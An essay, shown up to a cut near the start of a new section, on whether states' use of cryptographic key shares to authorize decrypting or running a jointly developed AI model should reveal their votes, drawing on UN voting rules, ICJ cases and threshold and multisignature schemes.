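# Ballot secrecy and accountability when states authorize actions with key shares

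## What using a key share reveals about a state's vote

Governments that built an advanced AI system together would also have to decide together what happens to it. The model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces, matter because anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run the system. A joint lab could encrypt that file and give each member state a piece of the decryption key, so that nobody can read the weights until enough members take part. The same technique can guard an order to release a model, shut down a data center or change the rules that chips enforce. Members would then depend less on one another's promises to respect a vote, because the action couldn't happen until enough of them used their pieces of the key.

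A state that uses its key share may reveal how it voted. International organizations have long had rules about who may see a vote, taking some votes by name and others by secret ballot. A joint lab would need similar rules, and they would have to account for cryptography that can reveal more or less than its members intended.

### How treaty bodies vote

Each member state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Under rule 87 of the Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, members normally vote by show of hands or by standing. Everyone in the hall can see who raised a hand, but the record doesn't list names. Any representative may instead request a roll call, in which an official reads out the members' names in English alphabetical order, starting with one that the President draws by lot. Each delegation answers "yes", "no" or "abstention", and the record lists each answer by name. When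 the Assembly votes by machine, a recorded vote replaces the roll call and a non-recorded vote replaces the show of hands. A single representative can again insist on a recorded vote, which puts every member's choice on the record.

The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations General Assembly voting data* (2025) covers recorded votes on adopted resolutions up to September 2025. It has 916,554 entries, each of them one state's vote on one resolution. Press reports carry the same detail within hours. When the Assembly reviewed its counter-terrorism strategy in 2026, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy* reported that 140 states voted in favour, three voted against (Argentina, Israel and the United States) and one abstained (Japan).

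Most resolutions leave no such record. The Assembly adopts about 72% of them by acclamation, according to the U.S. State Department, which reports to Congress on how other states vote and says that specific positions are hard to infer from consensus. In 2024 only 95 of 342 draft resolutions required a vote, according to department figures reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. But consensus hides a reluctant state's position only if nobody calls for a vote. Late in 2025 Denmark, speaking for the European Union, complained in one committee that "almost all previously consensual resolutions have been called to a vote", the United Nations reported.

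In a secret ballot, the Assembly announces the result without attributing votes to individual states. Rule 92 prescribes this method for all elections in the plenary (the full Assembly), and rule 103 is its counterpart for committees. Under rule 88, the President may let members explain their votes before or after the voting, except when the ballot is secret. A delegation can still tell a friendly government privately how it voted, but that government cannot verify the claim.

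In December 1977, when members were considering holding a session away from headquarters, UN lawyers examined whether the Assembly could vote secretly on other matters. In a memorandum that the United Nations has published alongside the rules, they found secret ballots only in rules 92 and 103. (They did not mention rule 141, in a later chapter of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, under which members vote on the appointment of the Secretary-General by secret ballot in a private meeting.) The lawyers did not think the rules' silence on other votes settled the matter. UN bodies had already used secret ballots to choose the seat of the UN's industrial development organization, the site of its trade and development secretariat and the venue of a session of the law of the sea conference, each time with the agreement of all members of the body. The lawyers advised that without such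 agreement a committee cannot decide to vote secretly, but the plenary can do so by majority, because the UN Charter gives it control over its own procedure.

A second memorandum, from February 1984, was stricter in tone. The lawyers wrote that UN organs had consistently read rules of this type as barring secret ballots except for elections. They had advised bodies such as the Assembly's main committees that an exception required both general agreement and a question akin to an election, such as the choice of one site among several. An organ with the power to suspend its own rules could still do so. Members also often agree to skip secret ballots that the rules require. They adopted the UN General Assembly's *Appointment of the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2021) without any vote, despite rule 141.

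In the Assembly, states may vote secretly when they choose among candidates or places, but on matters of substance any state can normally require the votes to be made public. By analogy, a vote on whether to decrypt a model's weights should be open. The analogy is loose, because the Assembly mostly makes recommendations while a joint lab would act on its decisions, but it still leaves it to those who want secrecy to justify it.

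The 1984 memorandum also states, in a footnote, that confidential proceedings and secret ballots have no logical connection. A closed meeting keeps outsiders from seeing votes that members can see, while a secret ballot hides each vote from fellow members too, even if the meeting is open to the press. This distinction applies directly to cryptographic voting, where a joint lab could want either kind of secrecy without the other.

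### Key shares, thresholds and signatures

A cryptographic key is a very large number. A computer can use the right key to make an encrypted file readable again. The holder of a private signing key can compute a digital signature on a message. The signature is a short string that anyone can check against the matching public key. The check fails if even one word of the message is changed, so a signature ties the signer to an exact text.

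*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), a request for designs from the US standards agency, describes threshold schemes, in which several parties jointly compute an operation such as signing or decryption. The private key stays divided among them, so no single party needs to hold it. Each party's piece is its key share. The threshold is the smallest number of parties whose shares suffice, so "6 of 9" means any six of the nine members. Standardization is at an early stage. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026, ahead of the full submissions.

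The usual way to divide a key goes back to the cryptographer Adi Shamir. To split a key *s* among nine members with a threshold of six, a dealer working modulo a large prime picks a random polynomial *f* of degree five with *f*(0) = *s* and gives member *i* the value *f*(*i*). Any six members can pool their shares to recover *f*, and therefore *s*, but five members learn nothing about the key because their shares fit every possible value of *s* equally well. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), a public specification of one threshold signature, uses this method.

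To sign, each member computes a contribution from its share and the message, then sends it to a combiner, the person or machine that assembles the final signature. The shares remain secret and can be used again for the next order. Whether the finished signature identifies the signers depends on the scheme's design. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), Boneh and Komlo distinguish signatures that identify every signer from signatures that reveal nothing about them, and add a hybrid that only the holder of a special key can trace. They illustrate the case for identifying signers with a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank wants to know which three executives approved it.

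### Signing an order and decrypting a file

Members of a joint lab could use their key shares to sign orders for a machine. A controller in the data center would store the group's public key and act only on orders with a valid signature, such as orders to start a training run, release a model, or shut down. Each new order would need a new signature, which the lab could file and an auditor could check years later. Someone with physical control of the building might still bypass this protection by replacing the controller or wiring around it.

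Joint decryption, by contrast, turns an encrypted file into a readable one, and whoever holds the readable copy can run the model, retrain it or pass it on without anyone's consent. Nothing in the decrypted file identifies the states that opened it. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry point out in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2026) that traditional threshold decryption provides no accountability, because a coalition large enough to decrypt can combine its shares into a "pirate decoder", a device that decrypts at will, with no risk that anyone will trace it to its makers. Boneh, Partap and Rotem described the commercial version of this danger in an earlier paper, *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* (2024), in which an outsider can offer to pay for key shares and the sellers make a risk-free profit.

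Decryption thus gives away more power than a signed order does and leaves less evidence. A lab can narrow this gap with special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes encrypting weights with the public keys of particular chips, so that only those chips can decrypt and run the model. A lab with such chips could have its members sign each order to run the model without ever giving anyone a readable copy of the weights. The approach is unlikely to withstand a physical attack that extracts a chip's private key unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially.

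### A lab with nine founding members

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organization on the transition to advanced AI, sketches a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt its model weights and distribute parts to each founder, if that proves technically feasible, and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, and all of them would have kill switches accessible to every founder's leadership. Both measures are meant to guard against a US defection, such as seizing the data centers once the project has succeeded. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of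 the specifics to be wrong.

The project would also hold ordinary votes under a separate rule, with votes proportional to equity. The United States has 52%, the other eight founders together have 15%, and 10% is reserved for countries in good standing. Other investors may buy the remaining 23%, though companies get no vote. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States can decide them alone. Major decisions, including deployment and the release of weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

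The model for this arrangement is Intelsat, which Western states founded in 1964 to run a satellite network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Most decisions were unanimous.

The draft treaty text in the appendix to the 2026 note requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions but omits the second condition, two thirds of the founders. This may be an oversight, but it would let the United States pass a major decision without any ally if only the founders' equity carries votes in the early years, since it would then hold 52 of 67 voting points, about 78%. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need nearly 15 more points, almost everything the other eight founders hold together.

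Neither calculation applies to the keys. If the project gives every founder one share of equal weight, the United States holds one ninth of the shares. It needs five partners to decrypt the weights, whatever its vote share, so the 6-of-9 threshold would restore for this one action the check that the treaty text leaves out. But 28 of the 84 possible sets of six founders exclude the United States, and any of these could decrypt the weights, even though no major decision can pass over American opposition. Voting and authorizing are separate events, and a state may act differently in each.

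### What a used share proves

A contribution to an authorization is good evidence of consent. Only the holder of a share can compute a valid contribution from it, and in the scheme of Connolly and colleagues the combiner can check each contribution against a particular member's public key. In a joint signature, each contribution is valid for only one message, so it is also evidence of what the member consented to. If Canada's share helped to sign an order to run a model for thirty days on a named cluster, Canada cannot later claim that it agreed to a one-hour test.

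The use of a state's key share does not prove that the state voted for the action. A thief or a disloyal official may have used the share. A government that opposed the action and lost the vote may still consent to it and contribute its share, because the treaty obliges members to carry out majority decisions. Observers who read that contribution as a yes vote would be wrong, and the mistake would be hard to correct if the vote was secret.

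An unused share reveals much less about a member's position than a used one. A roll call shows whether a delegation voted yes, voted no, abstained or was absent, but a key share can only express approval. Suppose that Germany's share is missing from an authorization by six of the nine founders. Germany may have opposed the action or abstained, or its officials may have been unreachable that night. It may also have been willing to approve, but the combiner had six contributions before Germany's arrived. If all nine founders approve and the combiner stops at the threshold of six, the three supporters whose shares were not used cannot be distinguished from opponents.

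Shares also go missing by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body of cryptographers, had to void its own election. Decrypting the result required key shares from all three trustees, and one trustee had irretrievably lost his, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association is adopting a threshold of 2 of 3 for future elections, as the journalist Graham Turner reported. If cryptographers can lose a key share, so can foreign ministries, and an observer who treated every missing share as a refusal would sometimes be wrong.

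Abstaining has a different effect under a key threshold than in the General Assembly. Under rule 86 of the Assembly, members who abstain count as not voting, so an abstention lowers the number of votes that a proposal needs. If nine states vote on an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority, and four vote in favor, two vote against and three abstain, the proposal passes because four is two thirds of six. Under a 6-of-9 key threshold, the same four supporters could not authorize the action, and the three abstentions would have the same effect as votes against it. A state that abstains in the Assembly to stay out of a dispute could not stay out of one in a joint lab by leaving its share unused.

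The specification by Connolly and colleagues lets the coordinator, their name for the combiner, choose any number of signers from the threshold up to the full membership. If a lab's coordinator invites all nine founders and waits a week for replies, a missing contribution reveals more than if the coordinator stops at the sixth, but it still does not distinguish opposition from abstention. The specification has no way to identify members who refuse to take part and leaves that to the surrounding application, so a lab that wants a record of refusals has to collect them separately, for instance as individually signed statements. Failed proposals also need separate records, because five contributions out of a necessary six produce no signature, and an archive of valid signatures will contain no trace of the attempt.

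### Who can see what

How much this reveals depends on who is observing. The combiner can learn the most because it receives each contribution separately, so Boneh and Komlo treat it as a party whom the members must trust with this information. In the procedure of Connolly and colleagues, the signers also learn who else is taking part, because each receives a list with an entry for every participant before signing. Their specification does not require the messages between signers and combiner to be confidential, so technicians who monitor the network might also be able to identify the participants unless the lab adds its own encryption.

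| Observer | Members sign an order | Members decrypt the weights | Some shares stay unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The order and signature, if the lab publishes them; names only if the signature carries them | Nothing, unless the lab announces it | At most, which names are missing |
| Fellow members | The list of participants, in some schemes, if they sign too; otherwise what the combiner passes on | Depends on the scheme and the combiner | At most, which members did not take part |
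| The combiner | Each contribution and its sender | Each contribution and its sender | Which members it asked and which did not answer |
| The lab's staff | That a valid order arrived; more if they run the combiner or its network | That the file is readable; more if they run the combiner or its network | Whatever the logs contain |

No row of the table shows why a member stayed silent. The other entries depend on whether a lab chooses a signature that identifies its signers or one that hides them, uses one combiner or several, and keeps or deletes logs.

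There are four views on whether using a key share should reveal a state's vote. The first is that anyone should be able to check who signed each authorization, because a state that helps unlock a dangerous system should answer for it. The second is that nobody should be able to tell who signed, because others could punish or bribe a state if they could see its choices. The third is that the signers should be hidden from the public, but the holder of a tracing key should be able to identify them if something goes wrong. The fourth is that states should vote by secret ballot, and key holders other than the states should carry out the announced result.

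## The view that every authorization should name its signers

Some of a joint lab's actions would be irreversible. The General Assembly can correct a bad resolution by passing another one, but nobody can recall a model's weights once outsiders have copied them. If a release turns out badly, later governments and courts will want to know who approved it. Supporters of named signatures therefore want the order itself to show who approved the release, in a form that no government can deny.

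They also point out that a citizen in a polling booth owes nobody an explanation, whereas a state's delegate votes on instructions from a government that answers to a parliament. If nobody can tell whose key shares opened the weights, a minister can tell parliament that the country resisted even though its share was among the six, and members would have no way to check.

Another danger is a rogue quorum. Six of nine founders could authorize an action that the treaty forbids, and the machine would carry it out. If the signature hid their identities, the other three would fall under the same suspicion. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin (2001), in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures*, warned that anonymity can encourage cheating. In their example, senior officers of a corporation enrich themselves by signing away its assets, and would do so more often with "a mathematical guarantee of anonymity". They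 offered no data, but the incentive they describe would apply to governments too.

### An objection inside NATO

A government's part in a joint decision can have legal consequences only if someone can prove it. In *Application of Interim Accord (judgment)* (2011), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether one state had objected to a decision made without a vote.

Greece and the country now called North Macedonia had quarreled since the early 1990s over the name "Macedonia", which Greece regards as the name of a region partly in its own territory. In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object if its neighbor applied to join international organizations to which Greece belonged, unless the organization was going to call the new member something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At a summit in Bucharest in April 2008, NATO decided not to invite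 the country to begin accession talks until the two sides had settled the name. North Macedonia sued Greece that November.

Greece replied that it had not vetoed anything and could not have, because NATO has no formal voting procedure. It argued that the allies had decided "unanimously" to defer the invitation, so the decision belonged to the alliance. In Greece's view, the Court could not judge that decision without also judging NATO and the other allies, over whom it had no jurisdiction.

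The Court rejected this argument by separating what Greece did from what NATO decided. Greece's promise covered its own conduct rather than any particular result, so objecting would break the promise whether or not it changed the outcome. The judges did not have to decide whether NATO's decision was due "exclusively, principally, or marginally" to Greece, or rule on the responsibility of any other ally. They also found nothing in the accord that limited the promise to organizations that hold votes.

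The Court relied on the Greek government's own words to establish that Greece had objected. In a 2007 diplomatic note to its allies, Greece called the name issue "the decisive criterion" for accepting an invitation. The prime minister told the Greek parliament in February 2008 that without a solution there would be no invitation, and in March the foreign minister said "we will block their accession". When the summit ended, the prime minister told the Greek people that the applicant country was not joining NATO "due to Greece's veto". Greece later wrote to members of the UN Security Council that it had been unable to consent. The Court concluded that Greece had objected and had broken the accord. It refused to order Greece not to make similar objections in future, as tportal's *ICJ* (2011) reported.

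Opponents of named signatures can also cite this judgment, since the Court reached it without any record of votes. But the Court could do that only because Greek leaders had boasted to their voters about what they had done. North Macedonia had the burden of proof, so a government that blocked the invitation in private and then pointed to the consensus might well have escaped responsibility. In a joint lab, the governments that most need identifying are likely to be the discreet ones, and a signature would identify them even if they admitted nothing.

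Greece's offense in this case was to object, and the signatures on an order don't record objections. If the lab's treaty forbade members to withhold consent for certain reasons, named signatures would do little to help enforce that rule. The lab would also need recorded votes or signed refusals.

### A secret ballot without reasons

The Court considered the opposite situation, a formal vote in which the voters were not named, in a dispute about aviation. In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates cut diplomatic relations with Qatar and closed their airspace to Qatari-registered aircraft. Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The Council has 36 member states and can settle disputes about the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction,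 but on 29 June 2018 it rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020).

The four states had asked for a roll call, but the Council voted by secret ballot. They appealed to the International Court of Justice, whose *ICAO Council (judgment)* (2020) records their complaints about the secret ballot, the lack of deliberation before it and the Council's failure to give reasons. Qatar answered that the Council's rules expressly permit secret ballots, and that the lack of reasons and open deliberation were "natural consequences" of choosing one. There is some logic in this, since members of a majority who don't know who else voted with them can't easily agree on a common explanation.

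The Court rejected the appeal. It held that the jurisdictional questions were objective questions of law, that the Council had answered them correctly, and that the Council's procedure had not fundamentally prejudiced the requirements of a just procedure. It did not rule separately on secrecy, but it added that it would be best placed to act on a future appeal if the Council's decision contained its reasons of law and fact.

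In a companion case decided the same day, Berman (2020), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Berman*, wanted a sharper rebuke of the Council. He agreed that the appeal had to fail but wrote that the Council appeared to have "hidden behind" the possibility of a secret ballot. He thought this put a procedural device above both the Council's rules for settling disputes and the Convention itself, and he called that "not legally acceptable".

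Supporters of named signatures can cite Berman's opinion, but the case as a whole supports them less than it first seems to. The Court did not treat the secret ballot as grounds for annulling the decision. It asked for reasons, which a list of the 23 states in the majority would not have supplied. A body can publish its reasons without publishing its votes. When the Council ruled in 2025 on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, ICAO announced that a formal document would set out the "reasons of fact and law". Russia appealed that decision to the Court in September 2025, as ASIL reported. Its grounds include the Council's handling of evidence and its standard of proof, which the judges could hardly review without written reasons.

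A joint lab could state the reasons for an action in the order authorizing it, so that every state that signed would endorse both. This would also work with hidden signers, but the public would then know only that enough states had endorsed the text.

### When a member state is responsible

Proving that a state approved an action does not make that state liable for it. The closest thing to general rules on this point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2011. *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* explains that the General Assembly took note of them that December and annexed them to a resolution. They are not a treaty, so they bind states only where they reflect existing law.

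Part Five of the *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations*, reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2011), deals with states. A state can be responsible if it knowingly helps an organization commit a wrongful act, directs and controls the organization in committing it, or coerces the organization into it. Under articles 58 and 59, however, what a member state does in accordance with the organization's rules does not by itself make it responsible for assistance or for direction and control. This would normally protect a founder that votes for a release under the lab's treaty and then contributes its key share.

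Two other articles are stricter toward members. Under article 61, a state is responsible if it gets around one of its own obligations by causing an organization to do something that the state itself could not lawfully do. Under article 62, a member is responsible for the organization's wrongful act if it has accepted responsibility toward the injured party or has led that party to rely on its responsibility. Responsibility under article 62 is presumed to be subsidiary, so the organization would ordinarily answer first. In a 2007 article listed by the SHARES Project, Jean d'Aspremont had argued for a broader rule, that members should answer together with the organization if they abuse its separate legal personality by exercising excessive control over its decisions.

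Suppose Japan has promised another country by treaty not to spread a certain kind of cyberweapon, then joins five other founders in releasing a model that can build one. To rely on article 61, the other country would have to show that Japan caused the lab to act. A named signature would prove that Japan took part. If exactly six founders signed, it would also prove that this particular authorization would have failed without Japan, though Japan could reply that a seventh founder was ready to sign in its place.

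Names would matter most after a rogue authorization, because an injured state would need to know which members to pursue. The articles protect states that participate in accordance with the lab's rules, so states that use their key shares in breach of its treaty lose that protection. The founders could also write into every order that its signers accept responsibility toward anyone whom the action wrongfully injures. Article 62 would then apply, and signing would have a definite legal consequence.

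### A bundle of separate signatures

The simplest way to name signers needs no shared key. Each founder generates its own private signing key, which serves as its key share, and gives the matching public key to the lab. The controller in the data center stores all nine public keys. To authorize an action, at least six founders sign the same order, and the combiner puts their signatures in one file. The controller checks each signature against its owner's public key and acts if at least six are valid.

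Cryptographers call a threshold signature that reveals its signers an accountable threshold signature. Boneh, Partap and Rotem call the bundle of signatures the "trivial" version in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, but it is also the most widely used. Bitcoin transactions that need several signatures work this way. Its main drawback is that the file size and checking time grow with the number of signers. In a common format each signature takes 64 bytes, so six take 384 bytes, which is negligible for a lab with nine members but would matter on a blockchain with thousands of signers.

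Micali and colleagues add to the bundle a requirement that each member sign the order together with a list of everyone who will sign it. Without the list, a state that wanted a model released, but did not want to answer for the release, could ask a friendly combiner to use its signature only if there were too few others. Micali and colleagues call such a combiner a "guardian angel". Because everyone signs the list, each state knows in advance with whom it will share responsibility, and the combiner cannot drop a name afterwards. However, one unresponsive state can hold up the rest, who then have to start again with a new list.

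An ordinary threshold signature does not identify its signers, and having the quorum add a list of names to the order does not solve this, because the quorum can lie. Any six founders can produce the group's signature on any text, including one that names other members. Micali and colleagues give the example of a group of six with a threshold of three, in which members a, b and c sign but list d, e and f. Blaming a member that did not sign is known as framing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the true quorum and the false list must share at least three members, so an investigator would know that at least three of the six listed states had signed, but not which ones.

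### One signature from several signers

An accountable-subgroup multisignature is as hard to forge as the bundle but can be as short as one ordinary signature. The version by Micali and colleagues builds on a signature that Claus Schnorr designed for a single signer. It uses three public numbers: a large prime *p*, a second prime *q* with *p* = 2*q* + 1, and a base *g* whose powers, modulo *p*, repeat after *q* steps. Raising *g* to a secret power is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Recovering the secret power from the result is the discrete logarithm problem, which no known method solves for numbers of that size on an ordinary computer.

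Each member *i* picks a random secret key *xᵢ* and publishes *Yᵢ* = g^*xᵢ* as its public key. This happens once, when the group forms. Signing an order then takes three rounds of messages.

In the first round, each signer picks a fresh random number *rᵢ*, computes the commitment *Rᵢ* = g^*rᵢ* and sends it to the combiner. In the second round, the combiner multiplies the commitments together and sends the product *R* back to the signers. Each signer feeds *R*, the order and the list of signers into a hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. The result is the challenge *c*. In the third round, each signer sends the response *zᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *c* × *xᵢ* (modulo *q*), and the combiner adds the responses to get *z*. The signature consists of *R* and *z*, and it accompanies the order and the list.

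To check it, a verifier recomputes *c*, multiplies the public keys of the listed signers and tests whether

g^z = R × (product of the signers' public keys)^c (modulo p).

The two sides are equal because multiplying powers adds their exponents. The sum *z* includes each signer's random number once, which gives *R*, and each signer's secret key multiplied by *c*, which gives the other factor.

For example, let *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 2. Canada's secret key is 3, so its public key is 2^3 = 8. Japan's secret key is 4, so its public key is 2^4 = 16. They pick the random numbers 5 and 2, which give the commitments 2^5 = 32, or 9 modulo 23, and 2^2 = 4. The product of the commitments is 36, so *R* = 13 modulo 23. Suppose the hash function returns *c* = 3. Canada responds with 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11, and Japan with 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, which is also 3. The sum of the responses is *z*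 = 6. The left side of the check is 2^6 = 64, or 18 modulo 23. On the right side, the product of the public keys is 128, or 13 modulo 23. Raising 13 to the power *c* = 3 gives 12 modulo 23, and multiplying that by *R* gives 156, which is also 18 modulo 23.

Suppose that Canada and Japan try to frame Germany, whose public key is 18, by listing it in Japan's place. The verifier multiplies 8 by 18 and gets a different product. Even if the challenge stayed the same, the right side would come to 2 and the check would fail. The challenge would also change, because the list is part of what the signers hash. To make the check succeed, Canada and Japan would need a response computed from Germany's secret key, which only Germany has.

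The challenge must come after *R*, because a forger who knew the challenge first could pick any *z* and work backwards to an *R* that satisfies the equation. Hashing *R* into the challenge prevents this. Without the random numbers, anyone who saw a response could divide it by *c* and learn the signer's secret key. A signer must also never use the same random number for two orders, because subtracting one response from the other would cancel out the random number and expose the key.

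Micali and colleagues proved their scheme secure against an adversary who controls the whole network and can corrupt any of the members. This adversary cannot produce a valid signature that lists an honest member unless that member signed the same order with the same list. The proof assumes that the discrete logarithm problem is hard and treats the hash function as perfectly random. It also requires each member to finish or abandon one signing session before starting another, so a lab using this version would have to process its orders one at a time.

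### Rogue keys

The check multiplies public keys together, and a dishonest member can exploit this when the group forms. Germany could wait until Canada and Japan have published their keys, then pick a number *s* and publish g^*s* divided by the product of those keys. When a verifier multiplies all three keys, Canada's and Japan's cancel out, leaving g^*s*. Because Germany knows *s*, it can sign any order on behalf of all three countries without asking the other two. In the small example, Germany would pick *s* = 5 and publish 6. The product of 8, 16 and 6 is 768, which has a remainder of 9 when divided by 23, as does 2^5.

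This rogue-key attack would defeat the purpose of a system meant to assign blame, because the record would show a joint decision when one state had acted alone. Micali and colleagues note that several earlier schemes were vulnerable to it.

Germany knows *s*, but it cannot know the secret key behind its published key without also knowing the sum of the others' secret keys. To block the attack, Micali and colleagues make every member prove that it knows its own secret key. All members first broadcast their public keys, each with a commitment. They hash everything they have received into one common challenge, and each member responds to it as it would when signing. Each member checks the others' responses before accepting the keys.

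The members must also make sure that they all checked the same keys. Each member therefore computes a short fingerprint of the full list of keys and includes data in its public key that lets a verifier recompute the fingerprint. If the fingerprints of all listed signers match, one honest signer is enough to guarantee that the others' keys are sound.

Group setup is still easy to get wrong. Ağırtaş and Yayla published one such scheme in January 2022, in *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup*. In a revision dated 23 November 2026, they reported that the original setup was insecure against an adversary who corrupts all but one member and chooses the corrupted members' keys. The new version requires members to prove that they know the secret numbers they contribute. A verifier can check its signatures in under two milliseconds for groups of up to 256.

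The plain bundle avoids this risk because the controller checks each signature separately and never multiplies keys. With only nine founders, a multisignature saves too little space to seem worth adding another way to fail. A lab might decide otherwise if millions of chips had to store and check the signatures.

### Flexible quorums and fresh keys

Later designs removed some of the inconvenience of the 2001 scheme. *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures* (Boldyreva, 2003) describes a scheme that needs only one round of messages. Each signer hashes the order to an element of a special mathematical group and raises it to the power of its secret key. The combiner multiplies the results into a single short signature. Nobody has to fix the list of signers in advance, which resolved a question that Micali and colleagues had left open, and members can work on several orders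 at once. But without a fixed list, a combiner can again act as a guardian angel, so a lab concerned about this would have to write the list of signers into the order itself.

A visible list of signers also lets the verifier apply rules more complicated than a minimum number of signers. Micali and colleagues suggest a company rule under which either the chief executive or three senior vice presidents must sign. Boneh, Partap and Waters, in *Accountable Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*, mention weighted thresholds, in which some signers count for more than others.

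Naming signers could fix a mismatch in Forethought's plan, where six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States even though no major decision can pass over its opposition. For signed orders, the controller could require signatures from six founders who together hold two thirds of the votes. If only the founders' equity counts, all 56 groups of six that include the United States would qualify, and no group without it would. Nobody would need a new key, because the controller would apply the rule to the list of signers it already reads.

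Keys also need protection against gradual theft. Boneh, Partap and Rotem describe an attacker who breaks into one member's system each week and copies its key share. Against a lab with a threshold of six, that attacker could sign anything after six weeks. Many threshold systems counter this with a proactive refresh. The members regularly replace their shares without changing the group's public key, so shares stolen in different periods can't be combined. A bundle doesn't allow this, because replacing a founder's private key means replacing the matching public key too.

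Their solution for larger groups has two layers. The members hold shares of a permanent key, which works only if all of them take part and doesn't need to identify anyone. In each period they generate a new set of accountable keys and use the permanent key to certify it. An order then carries the new public key, the certificate and the accountable signature. To frame a group of states, an attacker must obtain what it needs from all of them within a single period.

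This creates a political problem for a joint lab, because if every refresh requires all nine founders, a founder in dispute with the others can block it. The lab may prefer to use a bundle and load new public keys into its controllers from time to time. Boneh, Partap and Rotem consider changing public keys costly for companies that look after digital assets, but nine governments with a few data centers could probably manage it.

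If an attacker holds the current keys of six founders at the same time, it can sign an order that names all six, and the signature will remain valid even after the keys are refreshed. An accountable signature identifies a key's owner even if someone else used the key, so a government accused on the basis of one would want the right to show that its key was stolen.

### Decryption leaves no signature

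Everything so far concerns signed orders. A decrypted file contains no record of who decrypted it, so supporters of named authorizations need another way to attach names to decryption.

One remedy is to require a signed order before any decryption. Each founder could keep its decryption share in a sealed device that works only after checking an order with six valid signatures. Every proper decryption would then leave a record of who approved it, why and when. But the founders control their own devices, so six that wanted to act in secret could build replacements without the check, provided they had a copy of the encrypted file.

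The lab could make this harder by keeping the encrypted file in a guarded place, or by requiring an additional share alongside the founders' shares. A controller would hold that share and use it only after seeing a signed order. This would give the founders a record, but whoever ran the controller could block every decryption. Chips that never release a readable copy of the weights would reduce the original problem further.

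The other remedy is to trace the culprits afterwards. In their 2024 paper on threshold traitor tracing, Boneh, Partap and Rotem design the encryption so that an investigator with a pirate decoder can identify at least some of the members who made it, without opening it up. The general technique in traitor tracing is to feed the decoder a series of test files that look normal but that certain members' keys cannot open. If the decoder begins to fail when the tests exclude Australia's key, that key is probably inside. Sellers who expect to be traced this way can no longer count on a risk-free profit.

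Traitor tracing works well when a group keeps producing new encrypted files, because a buyer then needs a device that continues to work, and an investigator may be able to obtain it. Model weights are a single file, so six founders who wanted to leak them could decrypt them once, hand over the readable copy and destroy whatever they had used, leaving the investigator nothing to test. Tracing might still deter founders from selling lasting access to every future version of a model, but against a single theft of the weights the lab has to rely on physical security and on chips that keep the readable copy inside.

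### A permanent record of who signed

The main objection to this view is that powerful states and companies could use a public, permanent list of signers to see whom to punish. A state that has sold its consent could also use the list to prove to the buyer that it signed. A signature that anyone can verify would make such pressure easier, though how often open voting leads to it is a separate question.

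Supporters reply that states already accept this risk in the General Assembly, where any one of them can require a recorded vote. They add that an action as serious as releasing a dangerous model should be hard to approve, and that a government unwilling to be seen approving it has a good reason to refuse. Named signatures also protect a founder that did not sign, because it can prove this after a disaster. It could not do so under a scheme that hides the signers.

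A possible compromise is to show the signatures to the members and keep them from the public for some years. This depends entirely on everyone with access keeping the signatures secret, including the technicians who run the controllers, who would have to handle them every day. Anyone who obtains a copy of an accountable signature can verify it without help from the lab, so a single leak would be as convincing as official publication.

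The argument that publicity restrains governments also depends on the assumption that they are being pressed to refuse, when they could as easily be pressed to consent. If the United States wanted a model deployed and three founders did not sign, everyone would know which three, because the nine founders are well known. Observers could not be sure why each had not signed, but an angry ally might act before learning the reasons. Cryptography cannot solve this for supporters of naming signers, because a signature that identifies six of the nine founders also identifies the other three.

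## The view that nobody should be able to tell who signed

If a signature looked the same no matter which six founders made it, an angry ally would not know which states to punish. Washington would know that an order to deploy a model had passed, but not whether Canada had supported it. Supporters of hidden signers want to protect both states that refuse an action and states that approve one, since a founder that helped shut down a profitable model might also face reprisals.

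Supporters of secrecy also expect it to make votes harder to sell. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) lists three obstacles that usually defeat vote buyers. Vote buying is usually a crime, the seller cannot be sure of getting paid, and a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how the seller voted. A voter can take the bribe, or "simply drink your beer", and then vote as she likes. Criminal law is unlikely to stop one government from rewarding another, so a joint lab would depend mainly on ballot secrecy to prevent vote buying.

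Another argument for hiding the signers is security. Boneh and Komlo give the example of an organization that splits its web server's key among several machines and does not want attackers to learn which machines are online. Likewise, a thief who saw a series of orders with named signers would learn which founders' devices were in regular use.

### Dividing a key among three members

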